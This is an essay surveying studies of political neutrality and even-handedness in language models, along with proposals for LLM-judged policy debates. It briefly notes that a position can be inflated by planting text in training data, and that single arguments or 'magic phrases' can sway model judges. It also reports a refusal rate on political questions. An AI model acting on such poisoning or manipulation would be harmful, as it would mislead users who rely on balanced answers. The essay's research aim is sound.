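Stray's essay compares three answers from a small Llama model to the question of whether the war in Gaza is a genocide. The essay doesn't include a survey, but Stray expects the answer that lists arguments on both sides to come closest to equal approval. On such a divisive question, Stray thinks even the best answer might get only 20% approval from each side, because committed partisans tend to see balanced reporting as biased against them. Users' perception of slant, a related measure, has been easier to collect. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, a study by Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most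 popular models, and that a small change to the prompt produced more neutral answers that more users trusted.

### Who counts as a side?

The hospital survey left out the staff who would have to work evenings. If only 25% of them approved of the second briefing, because it doesn't mention their shifts, its score would drop from about 60% to 25%, and a different briefing might win. The result therefore depends on which groups the designer decided to ask.

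Stray says the sides depend on the issue, and software can find them by grouping people who hold similar opinions. The groups can differ in size but count equally, so the method favours minorities. However, Stray thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups.

Small or extreme groups are the hardest case. Suppose 2% of local people believe the hospital group invented its waiting-time figures. If they count as a side, any accurate briefing will get little approval from them and so score close to zero. They could also withhold their approval strategically until the briefing adopted their view. Stray would include a position if many people hold it or if it has consequences for many people. An opponent could exploit this rule by making a position look more popular than it is, for instance by planting text in a model's training data.

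Stray's example of a fringe view is the flat Earth. A model normally shouldn't argue both sides of this, but Stray would include the best flat-Earth arguments if the user believes them or if an important policy debate depended on the question, hoping that the arguments for a round Earth would prove more convincing. Including them avoids false balance only if the answer also makes clear how much stronger the evidence for a round Earth is, and an approval rate doesn't measure that. Stray expects equal approval to favour rigorous answers, provided the people surveyed value accuracy.

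### How far do arguments move a model?

*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tested whether models change their answers on contested issues when they read arguments written by people. It used 107 issues from Britannica's ProCon website, such as whether cities should remove historic statues. The models chose a side after reading no arguments, arguments for only one side, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for each side. Five models answered on all the issues and four more on the ten most divisive ones. All nine are from 2025 or earlier.

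In 38.6% of the combinations of model and issue, the model chose the same side at least 95% of the time without seeing any arguments. But a single argument was sometimes enough to change the result. When Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, it gave a negative verdict every time. Adding one argument in favour reduced the share of negative verdicts to 6.7%. For eight of the nine models, a single argument moved the answers by more than 50 percentage points on at least one issue.

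Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on removing statues before it read any arguments. With three arguments for removal and one against, it favoured removal 93.3% of the time, or about 14 to 1. With the proportions reversed, it opposed removal only 59.4% of the time, or about 1.5 to 1. The model may have responded unequally to the two sides, or the arguments for removal may have been better. We can't tell which from this experiment, because nobody matched the arguments for strength.

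Triedman and Shmatikov also give each model an "open-mindedness" score. For each set of arguments that reverses a model's most common answer, they multiply the change in its share of answers by a weight *w*:

score = 100 × (sum of w × change) / 9

The weight is 3 for balanced arguments, 2 for a three-to-one mixture and 1 for one-sided arguments. Suppose a model favours a proposal 67% of the time at first and 14% of the time after reading three arguments against it and one for it. This drop adds 2 × 0.53 = 1.06 to the sum, or about 12 points to the score for that issue.

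The score doesn't measure fairness. A model that went from 100% support to 51% would get no points. The score also gives the most weight to reversals caused by balanced arguments, which give a model little reason to change sides. The written definition of the change differs from the worked example and, read literally, would count a complete reversal as no change. The percentages for individual issues are therefore more informative.

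When the prompt contained no arguments, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on gun control 83.3% of the time. Its refusals on political issues disappeared once the prompt contained any arguments, even balanced ones. A developer who tested only the question by itself would conclude that the model doesn't take sides on political issues, but it might do so once a web search added arguments to the prompt.

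### Neutral in an answer, partisan as a judge

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast between answering and judging. They collected about 900 questions on which people disagree, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste and political controversies. Five models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, first answered the questions directly and could call them debatable. Each model then judged two short answers that another copy of it had written for opposite sides, and could declare a tie. Finally, two copies debated for three rounds before a third gave a verdict.

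All five models were much less neutral when they compared two answers than when they answered directly. They also became less neutral after debates on most kinds of question, including controversial ones. So a developer can't assume a model that gives balanced answers will be a neutral judge.

But a judge that picks a winner hasn't necessarily taken a side on the issue. The prompt asked which answer was more helpful, relevant, accurate and detailed, and one answer may have been better written. When the experimenters replaced the answers with single words such as "yes" and "no", GPT-4o became extremely neutral. If it had been choosing mainly by which side an answer took, we would expect it to have kept picking winners.

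Radharapu and colleagues also conclude that judges keep their initial stance whichever models are debating. Their evidence is that each judge declared ties about equally often with different debaters. A judge could declare ties equally often and still pick different winners, so this evidence doesn't contradict the large shifts that Triedman and Shmatikov measured.

Agreement between models is no better a test of neutrality. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, had pairs of models decide who was to blame in 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum, chosen because commenters disagreed about them. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash first disagreed and then agreed in 290 cases. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six cases altogether, so at least 284 of the 290 agreements were on its original verdict. Gemini changed its verdict in 41.2% of all cases.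 These results don't show that GPT-4.1 had the better moral judgement.

### Which arguments get a hearing?

A debate can give two sides equal space and still leave out many of the reasons people would give. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, compared 1,039 human-written essays from 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by five models on the same questions. They counted a main argument as unique if it had no close match among the others from the same group in the same debate. Of the human arguments, 65.3% were unique, compared with only 3.4% of the models'. When the question was whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended basic hygiene without an excessive pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument, and others discussed subjects such as advertising and religious purification.

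The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The newspaper invited its contributors, and editors tend to look for people who will say different things. The comparison also used a single typical argument for each model, which hides any variation between that model's essays. But the models' supporting reasons were less varied too. Among essays that shared a main argument, 41.0% of the human writers' reasons were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'.

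Asking the models for varied essays helped only partly. On questions with two clear sides, it lowered the share of essays in favour from 56.1% to 49.6%, close to the human share of 49.7%. But a typical model still produced only about half of the main arguments that people had made. Together, the five models produced 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made but only 67.8% of those that a single person had made. A designer who checks only the balance between the sides would miss these omissions. In the hospital debate, both sides might discuss cost and waiting times while neither mentions patients who depend on a bus that stops running at six.

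Model judges could make the problem worse. Kim, Chang and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, including reward models, which developers use to score outputs during training. All six tended to prefer essays with common arguments over essays with unique ones, although one of the differences between human essays wasn't statistically significant. Five of the six also preferred a model's essay to a person's when both made the same main argument. Unusual arguments aren't necessarily better, and the study didn't try to show that they are. But a judge with these preferences would disadvantage a side for using an unusual argument, even a good one.

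### How developers test for even-handedness

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that is closest to equal quality of advocacy. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, where the two prompts in a pair make the same request from opposing political viewpoints, such as a persuasive essay for each party's health policy. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both responses and checks three things:

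- *Even-handedness*: whether the two responses are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported.
- *Opposing perspectives*: whether they acknowledge the other side.
- *Refusals*: whether the model declined either request.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest even-handedness score, 97%, followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%). A model can score well by writing two equally one-sided essays. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its responses and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%.

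Claude didn't rank itself first, which is some evidence against self-preference. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the pairs, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar test. The higher agreement doesn't show that the models are better graders, since models share errors. Claude and GPT-5 also interpreted the standard differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one response politely avoided the request or made a noticeably more persuasive case. Rating indeterminacy therefore affects even-handedness too.

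Newer models score close to the top of the scale. Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site did not find how many pairs Anthropic used, who or what graded them, or the margin of error. In the site's own test, a judge from another company rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs, but even a perfect 36 would be consistent with a true rate of about 90%.

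OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) instead tests whether a model stays objective when the user's wording is slanted. Each of 100 topics has five questions, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1, checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than the other, and refusing without good reason. A one-sided answer isn't a fault if the user asked for one.

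OpenAI gives worst-case bias scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and reports that the GPT-5 models score about 30% lower. Neutral questions produced little or no bias, while charged liberal questions had the largest effect. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity also scored above zero. The grader has to decide where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", which includes deciding which viewpoints count as legitimate.

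Both companies use models as graders, and neither asks liberals and conservatives, as part of its test, whether the answers treat them fairly. Good scores on such tests also don't show what a model will do when it has to choose. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked models whom to vote for in nearly 500 American races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican 92% of the time, and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat 97% of the time. OpenAI objected that the study used a developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Such questions also seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found requests for voting advice in about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude. But a model judge regularly has to choose a winner, so the forced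 choice is closer to its job than a request for a balanced essay is.

### Is neutrality the right goal?

Anthropic argues for neutrality because a model that argues better for one side doesn't respect users' independence. Stray adds that a popular system will face a huge number of controversies its designers never foresaw, and that no designer could choose the right position on all of them. Stray bases equal treatment on the equal dignity of the people who disagree, which doesn't imply that their opinions are equally good.

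Stray rejects a version of neutrality in which a model must never change anyone's mind. Developers could train a model to have no effect on how people vote, but that training would reward it for hiding good arguments from anyone who might find them persuasive.

Critics can point out that neutral treatment may favour whoever is already stronger, and Stray accepts that fairness sometimes requires more than neutrality when power is very unequal. Radharapu and colleagues add that disagreement alone doesn't oblige a model to be neutral. Alcohol laws differ between countries, for example, and a developer may reasonably want its model to take a definite position in each country. Their collection includes a question about whether Adam and Eve were historical figures, and they acknowledge that people may disagree about whether such a question belongs there.

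The political centre is not the same as neutrality either. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish issues. The models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, with Grok as the main exception. But a text in the middle agrees with centrist voters, and if the parties moved, the same text could end up on one side.

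A neutral answer can also be less useful than the user hoped. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that people mostly wanted information, but were much more likely to ask Claude for help with a decision in contests that get little attention, such as elections for judges. A balanced list of arguments may not help someone much if they know nothing about either candidate.

### Debating policy before a model judge

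Some people want a model to reach a verdict on policy. In *LLM-judged policy debates*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson starts from the observation that conventional wisdom on policy often conflicts with details that experts know. Experts who point this out are accused of political bias. Models usually repeat the conventional wisdom too, but they also know most of the details, and can recognise a conflict when someone shows it to them. Hanson therefore suggests this procedure:

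1. Two debaters choose a policy claim and a model to judge it.
2. All three state their initial positions in about 100 words, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100.
3. Each debater submits an analysis of up to about 2,000 words that cites expert sources.
4. The model analyses both submissions and states its new position.
5. The debaters respond and the model revises its position, twice more. Its last position is the verdict.

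Hanson expects the verdict to depend less on conventional wisdom than the model's first answer did. But the model still starts from the conventional view, so a debater who challenges that view has more to prove than one who defends it. Readers can at least compare the initial score with the verdict to see how far each debate moved the judge.

One commenter objected that models are too easy to manipulate, so debates would become a search for magic phrases. This is a serious worry, because single arguments reversed verdicts in Triedman and Shmatikov's experiment. Another commenter disputed Hanson's claim that models are less likely than experts to be accused of bias, arguing that people on all sides already accuse models of bias and that nobody can trace how a model reaches a verdict.

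Hanson also suggests agreeing on a framework in advance, such as economic efficiency. In the hospital case, this would give the judge a way to compare shorter waits with the cost of the clinics, which the report doesn't provide. The judge would then decide only whether the clinics are worth extending if efficiency is what matters. An opponent who cares most about patients without cars could accept that verdict and still vote against the clinics.
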